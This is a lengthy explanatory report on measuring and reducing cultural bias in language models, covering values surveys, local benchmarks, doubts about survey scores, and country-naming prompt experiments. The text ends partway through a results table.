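# How much interventions reduce cultural bias in language models: the measured evidence

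## What cultural bias means here and how it is measured

When large language models answer questions about religion, family or manners, their answers tend to resemble those of people in rich Western countries. Researchers use the term "cultural bias" for a systematic gap between a model's answers and the values, knowledge or practices of a given population, when that gap is larger for some populations than for others. They have tried to narrow it by naming a country in the prompt, collecting preferences from people in several countries, training models further on cultural material, and building separate models for single countries or languages.

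*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) put fifteen questions from an international values survey to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model rated family, friends and work as "very important" in its life and religion as "not very important". Since a model has no religious life, its answer shows which kind of person it imitates by default. Secular values are typical of Scandinavia and Western Europe but far from the traditional values of much of the Global South, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4o with 107 countries and territories on ten such questions. GPT-4o's answers were closest to Finland's and furthest from Jordan's.

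### Three problems under one name

In studies, "cultural bias" refers to at least three problems. The first is a mismatch of values, where the model's answers on authority, abortion or trust in strangers differ from those of its users. The second is missing knowledge, such as which dish belongs to which festival or how a guest should greet an elder. The third is defaulting to Western habits and assumptions when a user asks for something like a letter of condolence or a travel plan. This is harder to notice because the user hasn't asked about culture.

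Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, cite a finding that even models built only for Arabic default to Western framing when the user writes in Arabic. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, looked for the same kind of bias in ordinary requests. In their example, some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among contrasting replies, and then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. In English, the models' replies almost always leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

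An intervention can improve a model on one of these problems and do little for the others. The measured improvement also depends a good deal on the format of the test. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with free answers from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Naming the country raised multiple-choice accuracy by 5.7 to 11.4 points and the cultural fit of free answers by 14.5 to 22.8 points. Free answers still scored lower than multiple-choice answers afterwards, so the multiple-choice test alone would have understated the effect of the intervention and overstated how well the models performed.

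Training a model on values also does not necessarily help it with a practical task. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an instruction-following Llama model on survey answers from ten linguistic regions, then asked it to recognise offensive language in each. Its average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 30.0 to 28.0. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in people. Among more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, a person's answers to an abstract values questionnaire only weakly predicted what that person would put first in a concrete situation. A model that matches Koreans' survey answers may therefore still give advice that few Koreans would give.

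### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

To measure a mismatch of values, researchers need a record of what people think. Many use the World Values Survey (WVS), in which representative samples in each country answer the same questions. Social scientists have run it in waves since 1981, covering more than 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* project page. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covers 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a catalogue entry from the German data archive GESIS. An eighth wave began in 2024, but comparisons that use the seventh set new models against opinions that are at least four years old. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) also cautions that the survey captures a country's mainstream views and not all of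 its views.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten items to condense the survey into a map with two axes. Eight are questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are indexes, one built from the aims respondents think the country should pursue and one from the qualities they think children should learn. Inglehart and Welzel reduced the ten items to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers on which respondents differ most.

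The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the horizontal axis from survival to self-expression values. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the horizontal axis measures how free people are from family obligations when they plan their lives. Some questions are more strongly linked to their axis than others, and a question's loading gives the strength of that link. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reproduces loadings of 0.70 for the importance of God on the vertical axis and 0.59 for a respondent's first choice of national aim on the horizontal axis.

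The Inglehart-Welzel map captures differences between countries better than differences between individuals. Inglehart and Welzel report that its two axes explain more than 70% of the variation between countries. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 individual responses, the axes explained 39% of the variation in those responses.

To place a model on the map, Tao and colleagues asked it the same ten questions, standardised its answers with the human averages and standard deviations, applied the human weights, and rescaled the two results to the map's units:

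x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

PC1 and PC2 are the scores on the two components. The researchers repeated this with ten wordings of the instruction for most models and averaged the points. Cultural distance is then the straight line between the model's point (x_m, y_m) and the country's point (x_c, y_c):

d = √[(x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²]

In an invented example, a model is at (3.0, 0.5) and a country is at (−0.6, −1.0). They differ by 3.6 horizontally and 1.5 vertically, so d = √(12.96 + 2.25) = √15.21 = 3.9. If an intervention moves the model's answers to (1.0, 0.2), the differences shrink to 1.6 and 1.2 and the distance falls to 2.0, which removes about half of the gap. GPT-4o's actual distances ranged from 0.20 for Finland to 4.10 for Jordan.

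A model can be a short distance from the correct point and still get individual answers wrong. The importance of God and national pride both count toward the vertical axis, so if a model understates a population's belief in the importance of God and overstates its national pride, the two errors can offset each other.

Other studies compare answers question by question, without using the map. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model's answer is from the full distribution of a country's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure improvement only by how much that distance shrinks.

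### Where in a model's training an intervention acts

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors. Most of a model's knowledge of any culture comes from this stage. Builders of regional models intervene here, either by pretraining a new model on local text or by continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on, for example, a large collection of Indonesian text.

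A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. In instruction tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers who want to change a model's cultural behavior use the same method with different examples, such as survey answers from one country or descriptions of local norms.

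Preference tuning usually comes next. People compare answers to the same request, and developers train the model to favour the kind of answer people chose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting far from a frozen copy of itself. Projects that gather preferences from several countries supply data for this stage, but the model can learn only the distinctions those pairs contain. A religious person choosing between two secular answers, for example, cannot express a preference for a religious one.

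Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so developers usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer uses W + BA. Adilazuarda and colleagues set the shorter side of B and A to 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the original 16.8 million. They trained a separate set of these matrices for each culture and used the set that matched each question. LoRA works with both SFT and DPO.

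Cultural prompting tells a trained model to answer as a person from a named country, without changing its weights. Local test suites, which people from a culture write or check, don't change the model either, but they give developers a goal for improving it.

### Whether a country's average is the right target

Much of this research scores a model by its closeness to a country. Researchers disagree about whether closeness is what anyone should want.

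One argument for aligning models to each country's culture comes from people's use of chatbots to write emails and posts. Tao and colleagues worry that a model with a strong lean will lead these users to express more trust in strangers or more support for gender equality than they feel, which misrepresents them to their readers and, over many users, could shift the culture itself. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, also see a fairness problem. Every model has some default, and a model aligned to one population is by the same measure misaligned for others. The countries furthest from the default generally have the least data and computing power to correct it. Yao and colleagues object to adapting to each user instead of each country because this takes a lot of data about every user, and because individual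 preferences do not settle how to behave toward a mother-in-law or an employer, where shared expectations count.

One objection is that an average describes few people. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, a substantial share of participants fell into each quarter of the map. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed least when they judged situations from their own country, presumably because they know the exceptions. A model can also match the average by giving everyone the same answer. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that scores based on group averages cannot detect this. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) found that models that match a human consensus tend to overstate it.

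Using the distribution of judgments within a community as the target, as Yao and colleagues do, answers part of that objection, because a model that left out a minority's judgments would score lower.

Statistics cannot answer the other objection, that a majority can be wrong or can harm people. One of the ten map questions asks how justifiable homosexuality is. In a country where most people answer "never", a model reduces its cultural distance by answering "never" too. Llama-3.1-8B avoided this problem in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests by refusing to answer questions on homosexuality or abortion under any wording. Dao-Sy and colleagues, whose method steers models toward countries, acknowledge the objection under the heading "Alignment is not legitimacy". Their scores measure agreement with what a population said, and do not show that the majority's preference should govern a decision. They advise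 developers to put a user's stated preferences first and never to infer a person's values from nationality. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows local versions of ChatGPT to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and applies the company's human-rights limits everywhere.

The value of a smaller distance seems to depend largely on what the model is used for. A close match is accuracy when a model predicts how Jordanians would answer a poll, but it is much less clear that the national average should decide the answer when a model advises a Jordanian teenager. Wedgwood and colleagues report their scores without taking a side, and a smaller distance is best read just as neutrally.

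### What to ask of a reported improvement

Studies of cultural bias use different models, countries and scales, so a headline figure means little without details of the experiment.

An intervention's effect is how much it narrows the gap between a model's answers and a country's real answers, which is easy to confuse with how far the model's answers move. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a given country would answer, its answers moved by 0.261 on the 0-to-1 scale. Most of that movement brought them no closer to the country's real answers, and the gap shrank by only 0.073, from 0.343 to 0.270.

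The measured improvement also depends on the baseline. Dao-Sy and colleagues simulate four residents of each country and use their combined verdict to correct the model's choices in moral dilemmas. With a mid-sized Qwen model, their method beat the uncorrected model in 18 of 20 countries when the uncorrected answers came from a separate run, but in only 10 of 20 when they came from the same run. Prompt wording can distort a comparison as much as the baseline can. Nguyen and Ahmad moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map just by changing the tone of the instructions, which is more than the gain in the invented example above.

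An intervention may also make a model's results worse for other countries or weaken its other abilities. After the survey training described earlier, the Llama model's average score on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, fell from 45.4 to 42.8.

Testing an intervention on questions it was not designed for shows how far its gains generalize. The simulated residents also helped with judgments of social norms and with a separate set of opinion polls. On two other tests, one of them about the Middle East and North Africa, naming the country or averaging the residents' answers worked better.

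Who can use a method depends on the resources it requires. Adding a sentence to a prompt requires almost none. Simulating the four residents requires no training, but it takes five prompts for every decision, each run twice with the answer options swapped, and access to scores that some commercial services do not expose. Fine-tuning takes data and computing power, and collecting preferences takes thousands of paid participants.

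## Tests written by local people, and how far survey scores can be trusted

Local test suites contain questions whose answers count as right or wrong, so they can show what a values survey cannot, such as whether a model knows what Ethiopian children eat as a snack or whether an Egyptian dinner guest should clear the plate. Five of the best-known suites differ a good deal in how local they are and in what a high score means.

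### How the suites are built

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *BLEnD* to cover everyday facts that rarely appear on Wikipedia. They asked at least two people from each of 16 countries and regions to propose questions about food, sport, family, school, holidays and work. After dropping duplicates and questions that fit only one country, they had 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Five people from each place then answered every question, and almost all of them had lived there for more than half their lives. Including translations and a multiple-choice version, *BLEnD* has about 52,600 question-answer pairs in 13 languages.

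In the short-answer version, a model's answer counts as correct if it matches what any of the five people said. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the most popular local answer, and the wrong options are answers that people gave in other countries. The most popular answer received only 3.16 votes out of 5 on average, so a model can lose a point for an answer that many locals would accept.

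Asking the same questions everywhere makes countries comparable, but it also produces some odd questions. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) objects to a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria. BLEnD's records support the complaint, since Northern Nigerians answered "I don't know" 1.9 times per question on average, compared with 0.4 for South Koreans. Myung and colleagues leave out questions that three or more people could not answer, but this removes only the worst cases.

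The first version of CulturalBench, released in 2024, had 1,227 questions about 45 countries and regions, and five people checked each question. A typical question is "What utensils do the Chinese usually use?" In the easy format, the model picks one of four options. In the hard format, it judges each option true or false and must get all four right, so guessing succeeds one time in sixteen. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.5% on the hard format, 27.3 points lower than on the easy one, while people scored 92.6%. Models did particularly badly on questions with several correct answers because they tended to settle on one.

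Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NORMAD*, tested whether models can apply a norm to a situation. Their suite, NormAd, has 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries. In one of them, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The model must say whether this was acceptable, with "neutral" as a third possible answer. The story does not mention a country, and the researchers supply context at one of three levels:

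- Country: the scene takes place in Egypt.
- Country and value: the scene takes place in Egypt, where guests should show appreciation for the host's effort.
- Rule of thumb: a guest should leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance.

The task is close to reading comprehension when the prompt includes the rule of thumb, but it requires knowledge of the Egyptian custom when the prompt gives only the country. GPT-4 was right 87.6% of the time with the rule, while the best models scored 59–63% with the country and value and 51–56% with the country alone. People scored 95.6% with the rule and 91.6% with the country and value, although the second figure comes from 36 stories about three countries. Some of the models' shortfall has little to do with culture, since the best models averaged 42% on stories that neither followed nor broke a norm, even when the prompt contained the rule.

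NormAd involved local people only indirectly. GPT-4 wrote the stories from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with communities around the world. Paid workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300 stories. Rao and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have an advantage on stories it wrote.

For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 existing multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 52 countries. Native speakers checked the 60% that the team extracted itself, and the rest came from published test sets. Some questions have different answers in different countries, such as a driving-exam question about a speed limit. But by the researchers' count, 34.4% of the questions need no regional knowledge, and only 16.4% concern a region's culture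 or history. The subset they used to score models leans more toward regional subjects. Even so, a high score mainly means that a model could pass local exams, and it is weak evidence that the model knows everyday customs such as how to greet an elder.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test devoted to India, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages on subjects from architecture and food to law and religion. The 261 experts who wrote and reviewed the questions include a Malayalam poet, a Punjabi composer and a chess grandmaster. Models answer in free text. For each question, experts list what a good answer should include or avoid and assign points to each item. Another model checks the answer against the list, and the score is the share of available points that the answer earns.

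OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed. This leaves room for progress, but it makes the early scores low by design and may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors. Some of the failures will have been due to chance, so the same models would probably score slightly higher on a second attempt without any real improvement.

### How scores have changed since 2024

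GPT-4o was the best model on the original INCLUDE in November 2024, scoring between 76.2% and 79.0% depending on the prompt. When Alibaba Cloud released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, it published a comparison table listing scores of 87.5% for GPT-5.2 and 90.5% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the best model's error rate more than halved in fifteen months.

A larger successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, November 2026), contains more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. It separates regional facts that English reference works document well, such as major historical events, from facts that appear mostly in local sources, such as folk practices and home cooking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions asked in their original language.

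| Model | Widely documented regional facts | Facts mainly in local sources | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 80.0 | 57.0 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 68.5 | 46.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 66.9 | 43.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 62.7 | 43.1 | 58.6 |

These scores are lower than those from February because the new test is harder. Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.6% on the old test and 54.5% on the new one, although the 70.6% came from a prompt with five worked examples.

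The table also allows a cleaner comparison of older and newer models, because they all answered the same questions. Google's Gemma gained 10 points on locally documented facts between its third and fourth generations, at a similar size. It gained slightly more on widely documented facts, so the gap between the two did not narrow. Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen gained 4 points on widely documented facts and none on local ones, so a new generation can apparently improve without learning more about local life. The division between the two kinds of fact is approximate, because GPT-5.5 sorted the questions and its labels matched human annotators' labels only 76% of the time.

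Progress on BLEnD is harder to judge. In 2024, the 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested averaged 79.2% on short-answer questions about the United States in English and 12.2% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), the report on a research competition that used BLEnD, gives GPT-4.1's multiple-choice scores as 95.2% for the United States and 77.2% for Ethiopia. Much of the difference from the 2024 results must come from the format, since picking one of four options in English is far easier than producing the right phrase in Amharic. The winning entry scored 98.5% overall and about 96.5% on Ethiopia, so the multiple-choice version has little room left to show improvement. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), a report by one of the teams, says the organisers withheld BLEnD from training so that entrants could not memorise it. The underlying models may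 still have seen some of it, because the dataset has been public since 2024.

### From a test score to a less biased model

A test can reduce bias only if a developer acts on the results, and the evidence for the necessary steps is uneven.

1. The test has to show where models are weak. INCLUDE-2.0 does this well. On 13.6% of its regional questions, 23 models as a group did no better than chance in either the local language or English. The share exceeds 30% in a few countries, and among countries with many questions it is highest in Ghana and Nigeria.
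2. The developer has to work out why. Asking each question in two languages helps here. On region-specific questions, all four commercial models were more accurate in the original language, while 18 of 20 open-weight models were more accurate in English. Weak language skills therefore seem to explain part of the open-weight models' errors.
3. The developer has to change the model's training in response. No developer appears to have documented such a change. OpenAI writes that tests like IndQA can "provide a north star for improvements" and reports that its models have improved on Indian languages, but it does not connect the improvement to any change in training. Alibaba's release table shows only that the company ran INCLUDE. The closest public example is the BLEnD competition, where academic teams built systems specifically to do well on the test.
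4. The change has to improve answers to questions outside the test. Training on local material can raise scores, since Myung and colleagues found that models from China and South Korea did comparatively well on questions about their own regions. Their developers did not build them in response to BLEnD, however, and a higher score on one suite does not show that ordinary users get better answers.

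Developers publish little about their training data, so some may have made such changes without announcing them. For now, the case for using local tests to reduce bias rests on their ability to find problems. It is unknown whether any large developer has fixed a problem because a local test found it.

### Whether a survey score is a property of the model

Test suites at least have an answer key. When researchers give a model a values survey, they have to assume that its answers reveal something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identify three assumptions behind this practice:

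- Stability: the model's cultural alignment would look about the same if the researchers presented the questions differently.
- Extrapolability: a model that is close to a culture on a few issues is also close to it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make the model answer as people from a named culture would.

They tested these assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used the models' most predictable setting for nearly all experiments and repeated each query three times.

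The stability test used 180 questions from a collection of international opinion surveys with answers from 15 countries. One variation reversed the order of the answer options, so that "very important" came last instead of first. Another asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The country a model appears to resemble could therefore change with the order of the options.

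They also looked for preferences that a model reveals indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters from job applications in pairs, so that the two letters leaned toward opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. The dimensions came from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures with six of them. With 100 pairs for each dimension, the researchers asked the five models which letters they preferred and varied the way they asked:

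| What the researchers changed | Largest effect on the ratings | Dimension with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model gave reasons | 0.770 | Long- or short-term orientation |
| The model's role (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) | 0.367 | Long- or short-term orientation |
| Whether it compared two letters or rated each alone | 0.168 | Indulgence or restraint |
| Whether the scale had 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.088 | Indulgence or restraint |

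The effects for role and scale length are standard deviations of the average ratings, and the other two are differences between averages. Only 13 of the 24 combinations of a change and a dimension produced a shift with a p-value below 0.01, and preferences about hierarchy hardly moved. Changing the role also may not be trivial, since a career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter. The effect of asking for reasons is more troubling, because researchers often treat that choice as a technical detail.

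To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues used Hofstede's own 24-question survey and the 65 countries with complete human data. They divided the countries among the five models and told each model to answer as a typical person from each of its countries. An algorithm then grouped the countries by similarity, first using all six dimensions and then using every smaller selection of them. The researchers compared each later grouping with the six-dimension one using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Agreement was close to random with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 with nearly all of them, as one would expect when the two groupings use almost the same data.

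Human answers showed the same pattern, so this result is not specific to language models. Researchers who find that a model matches Japan on individualism still have little reason to think it matches Japan on anything else. They would miss this problem if they trained a model on a few survey questions and tested it on the same ones.

To test steerability, the researchers returned to the 180 opinion questions and the 15 countries. They first used a prompt from earlier research that tells the model to imagine being a person from the country. They then had a program search for a better prompt, using half of the questions and the human answers to them. They divided the average distance between the models and the people they were imitating by the average distance between people of different countries, and got 6.14 with the first prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. Even the best single model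 had a ratio of 1.38, which means that its answers were, on average, further from those of a country's people than the answers of people from other countries were.

The ratio probably exaggerates the failure, because a country's figure is an average over many people, while a model in its most predictable setting picks one option. A single Brazilian would also be some distance from the Brazilian average. The improvement from 6.14 to 1.94 means that the prompt caused a large part of the original failure. The result is still a problem for studies that use one simple instruction and treat the answers as the best the model can do.

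Khan and colleagues end with a case study of how the answer options offered to a model can produce a finding. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on a test in which it had to choose between saving people from one country or another. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a five-point scale that included "No preference", and GPT-4o chose that option every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

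The ranking may still have been real, because a forced choice can reveal a weak tendency that may not show when a neutral option is available. The more informative format depends on how the model will be used. A model that has to rank applicants from different countries, for example, cannot answer "No preference" to every comparison. Khan and colleagues write that alignment may hold in specific circumstances and that their results do not make survey-based evaluation fundamentally invalid.

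### Models that place every country near the average

A stable survey score can still be misleading. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's survey to ten models, five American and five Chinese. Each model played an average person from each of 20 countries and answered in 20 languages. Real countries differ widely on the survey's six dimensions, but the models' scores for all 20 clustered near the middle of nearly every scale.

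This makes a plain distance score unreliable, because a country that is near the middle will seem well represented. India had the smallest distance of the 20 countries, but Sukiennik and colleagues call this incidental because the models gave middling answers for every country and India's real answers happen to be middling.

The same effect can make an intervention look successful when it has taught the model nothing about any country. Suppose that three countries score 20, 50 and 80, and that a model with a Western lean answers 80 for all of them. Its cultural distances are 60, 30 and 0, an average of 30. If an intervention makes the model answer 50 for all of them, the distances become 30, 0 and 30, and the average falls by a third, to 20. But the model still gives the same answer for all three countries, and its answer for the country at 80 is less accurate than before.

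Sukiennik and colleagues propose a "deviation ratio" to correct for this. With c for the country's real score on a dimension, g for the average of all countries and m for the model's score, it is:

deviation ratio = average of |c − g| ÷ average of |m − c|

The averages run over the six dimensions, and the model's error is also averaged over three trials. A model that always answered with the global average would have m = g, so its ratio would be 1 for every country. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, Germany 1.13 and India 1.02, while Bangladesh had the lowest ratio, 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries were below 1, which means that the models as a group did worse for those countries than a fixed answer at the global average would have, even though the prompt told them which country to represent.

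The ratio is also flawed, because its numerator is near zero for a country close to the global average, so a model can represent that country quite accurately and still score badly. It works better as a check alongside the plain distance than as a replacement. A simpler check is to compare the model with a baseline that gives every country the same answer, just as researchers compare trained models with a baseline that always gives the majority's answer.

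### How much of the problem averaging solves

Researchers who use surveys can reasonably reply to Khan and colleagues that, if a question's wording changes the answer at random, they can ask it in many ways and average the results, as Tao and colleagues did with ten wordings. If each wording shifted the answer independently with a standard deviation of 0.114, as large as the difference between countries, the average of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.114 ÷ √10, or 0.036. Asking every question with the options in both orders also cancels any constant preference for the first or last option.

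Averaging works less well when the wordings have something in common. If all ten versions of an instruction are formal, averaging them doesn't remove the effect of tone, which Nguyen and Ahmad found can by itself move a model a long way on the cultural map. Averaging also doesn't help researchers decide whether to offer a neutral option, because answering with one is a different task from answering without one, and the mean of the two results describes neither. It can't show that answers to ten questions predict answers to others, and it doesn't change the results for models that give every country the same middling answer.

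This instability matters less, though, for measuring an intervention than for describing a model. If a wording makes a model seem more secular by the same amount before and after training, the error cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. Subtraction doesn't remove the error when the intervention changes how the model reacts to the format. Naming a country in the prompt changes the wording, so some of its effect may have nothing to do with the country. Similarly, fine-tuning on survey questions may mostly teach a model how to fill in surveys.

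The instability that Khan and colleagues found seriously weakens claims such as "this model has Finnish values", especially when they rest on one prompt. It casts less doubt on a large improvement that appears across many wordings, but small improvements from a single wording deserve little trust. Their experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may answer more consistently. That would reduce the effects of wording and option order, but scores would still depend on which questions were chosen.

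### What a before-and-after comparison needs

A comparison that could withstand these objections would have most of the following features:

- The researchers use the same questions, several wordings and both option orders before and after the intervention. They report how much the result varies between wordings, and the improvement is clearly larger than that.
- They choose the questions, formats and analysis in advance and publish the plan, as Khan and colleagues recommend. Otherwise it is too easy to report whichever format gives the best result.
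- They include a control that changes the model or prompt in a similar way without the relevant cultural content. For cultural prompting, this could mean naming the wrong country.
- They compare the result with a fixed answer for every country, to check that the model has learned to distinguish countries and has not just moved toward the middle.
- They test questions that played no part in the intervention, in more than one format. *CultureForest* (2026), a suite of 5,378 items from 53 countries and regions, asks each item as a multiple-choice question, as a series of yes-or-no judgments and as an open question.
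- They report results for each country or language and the gap between the best and worst served, which *CultureForest* also does. An average can hide a great deal: on INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall score, but another model did better in 36 of the 91 languages, although the difference was statistically significant in only 8.
- People from the culture check the questions and a sample of the model's free answers. In BLEnD, such a check found that GPT-4 answered almost any food question about West Java with seblak, a famous local dish. An automatic score would have marked those answers wrong without revealing that the model was repeating a stereotype.

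## Naming the country in the prompt

The easiest intervention is to add a sentence telling the model whom to answer as. An early trial with GPT-3 and five countries had gone badly. Tao and colleagues then tested the idea on 107 countries and territories, using five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They first asked each model to answer the ten map questions as "an average human being". Then they repeated the questions for every country, adding that this human being was born and living there. Each result is again an average over ten wordings, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could test more than one.

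| Model | Mean distance, no country | Mean distance, country named | Reduction | Countries where the distance fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

Naming the country removed more than a third of the average gap for the three newer models and much less for the two older ones. GPT-3 improved for more countries than GPT-4o did, but by smaller amounts. GPT-4o's remaining distance, 1.57, is about the distance between its default answers and Uruguay.

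Naming the country can substantially increase the distance for some countries even when the average hardly moves. With GPT-4o, the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but it rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. The average of these three went from 2.23 to 2.24, although each changed by more than 1.5.

Finland's result is partly explained by GPT-4o's default answers, which were already so close to Finland's that almost any change had to make them worse. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, also among the five countries with the largest increases in distance, started within 0.6 units of the default too. Still, an increase of more than two units is a serious error. Taiwan's result also got worse, even though it started at about the average distance and had plenty of room to improve.

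A developer who added the user's country to every prompt would therefore have made GPT-4o less accurate for 29% of countries. Naming the country only where a test showed an improvement would avoid most of this harm, but someone would have to test every country again for each new model.

Tao and colleagues report no control in which they named the wrong country. But the result for Jordan makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's answers simply moved to the middle of the map, because Jordan was the country furthest from its default.

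### Open-weight models and prompts written by software

All five of these models are now old and came from one company. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with five open-weight models and a shorter instruction, "You are a citizen of [country]." They also tested whether software could write a better prompt than a person could.

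Their software, DSPy, optimises the wording of an instruction. A second model proposes several instructions. The model under test uses each one to answer the ten questions for a set of countries. The software measures the average distance from the human answers and uses these scores to choose what to try next. Eren and colleagues optimised the instruction on 80% of the countries and tested it on the other 20%, and did this five times so that every country was in the test group once. The last column gives the results of the best method, which used a large model to propose the instructions.

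| Model | No country | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The hand-written prompt reduced the average distance by 29% to 56%, so Tao's result extends beyond OpenAI's commercial models. Optimisation raised the reduction to between 51% and 71% for four of the five models, but Llama 3.3 did better with the hand-written prompt. The results also depended heavily on which model proposed the instructions. When Eren and colleagues used a very small one with the same method, the optimised prompts did worse than the hand-written prompt for three of the five models.

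The optimiser is given people's answers from most countries, which someone writing a prompt usually doesn't have. Tests on the other countries show that its instruction does more than encode those answers. But every test used the same ten questions, so the instruction may just be well suited to this survey. Khan and colleagues' optimised prompt also helped a lot but left a large gap.

The gains were again very uneven. The optimised prompt moved GPT-OSS 120B closer to Jordan by 4.29 units but closer to the United States by only 0.14.

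### Newer models and other ways of asking

Wedgwood and colleagues tested newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions, ten times as many as the map uses. They compared four prompts for 13 combinations of language and country. All four asked the question in the local language. One added nothing else, and the other three added "I am from [country]", "Answer as if you are from [country]", or a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much of the gap each prompt removed, compared with asking the question in English without naming a country. A minus sign means the gap grew.

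| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

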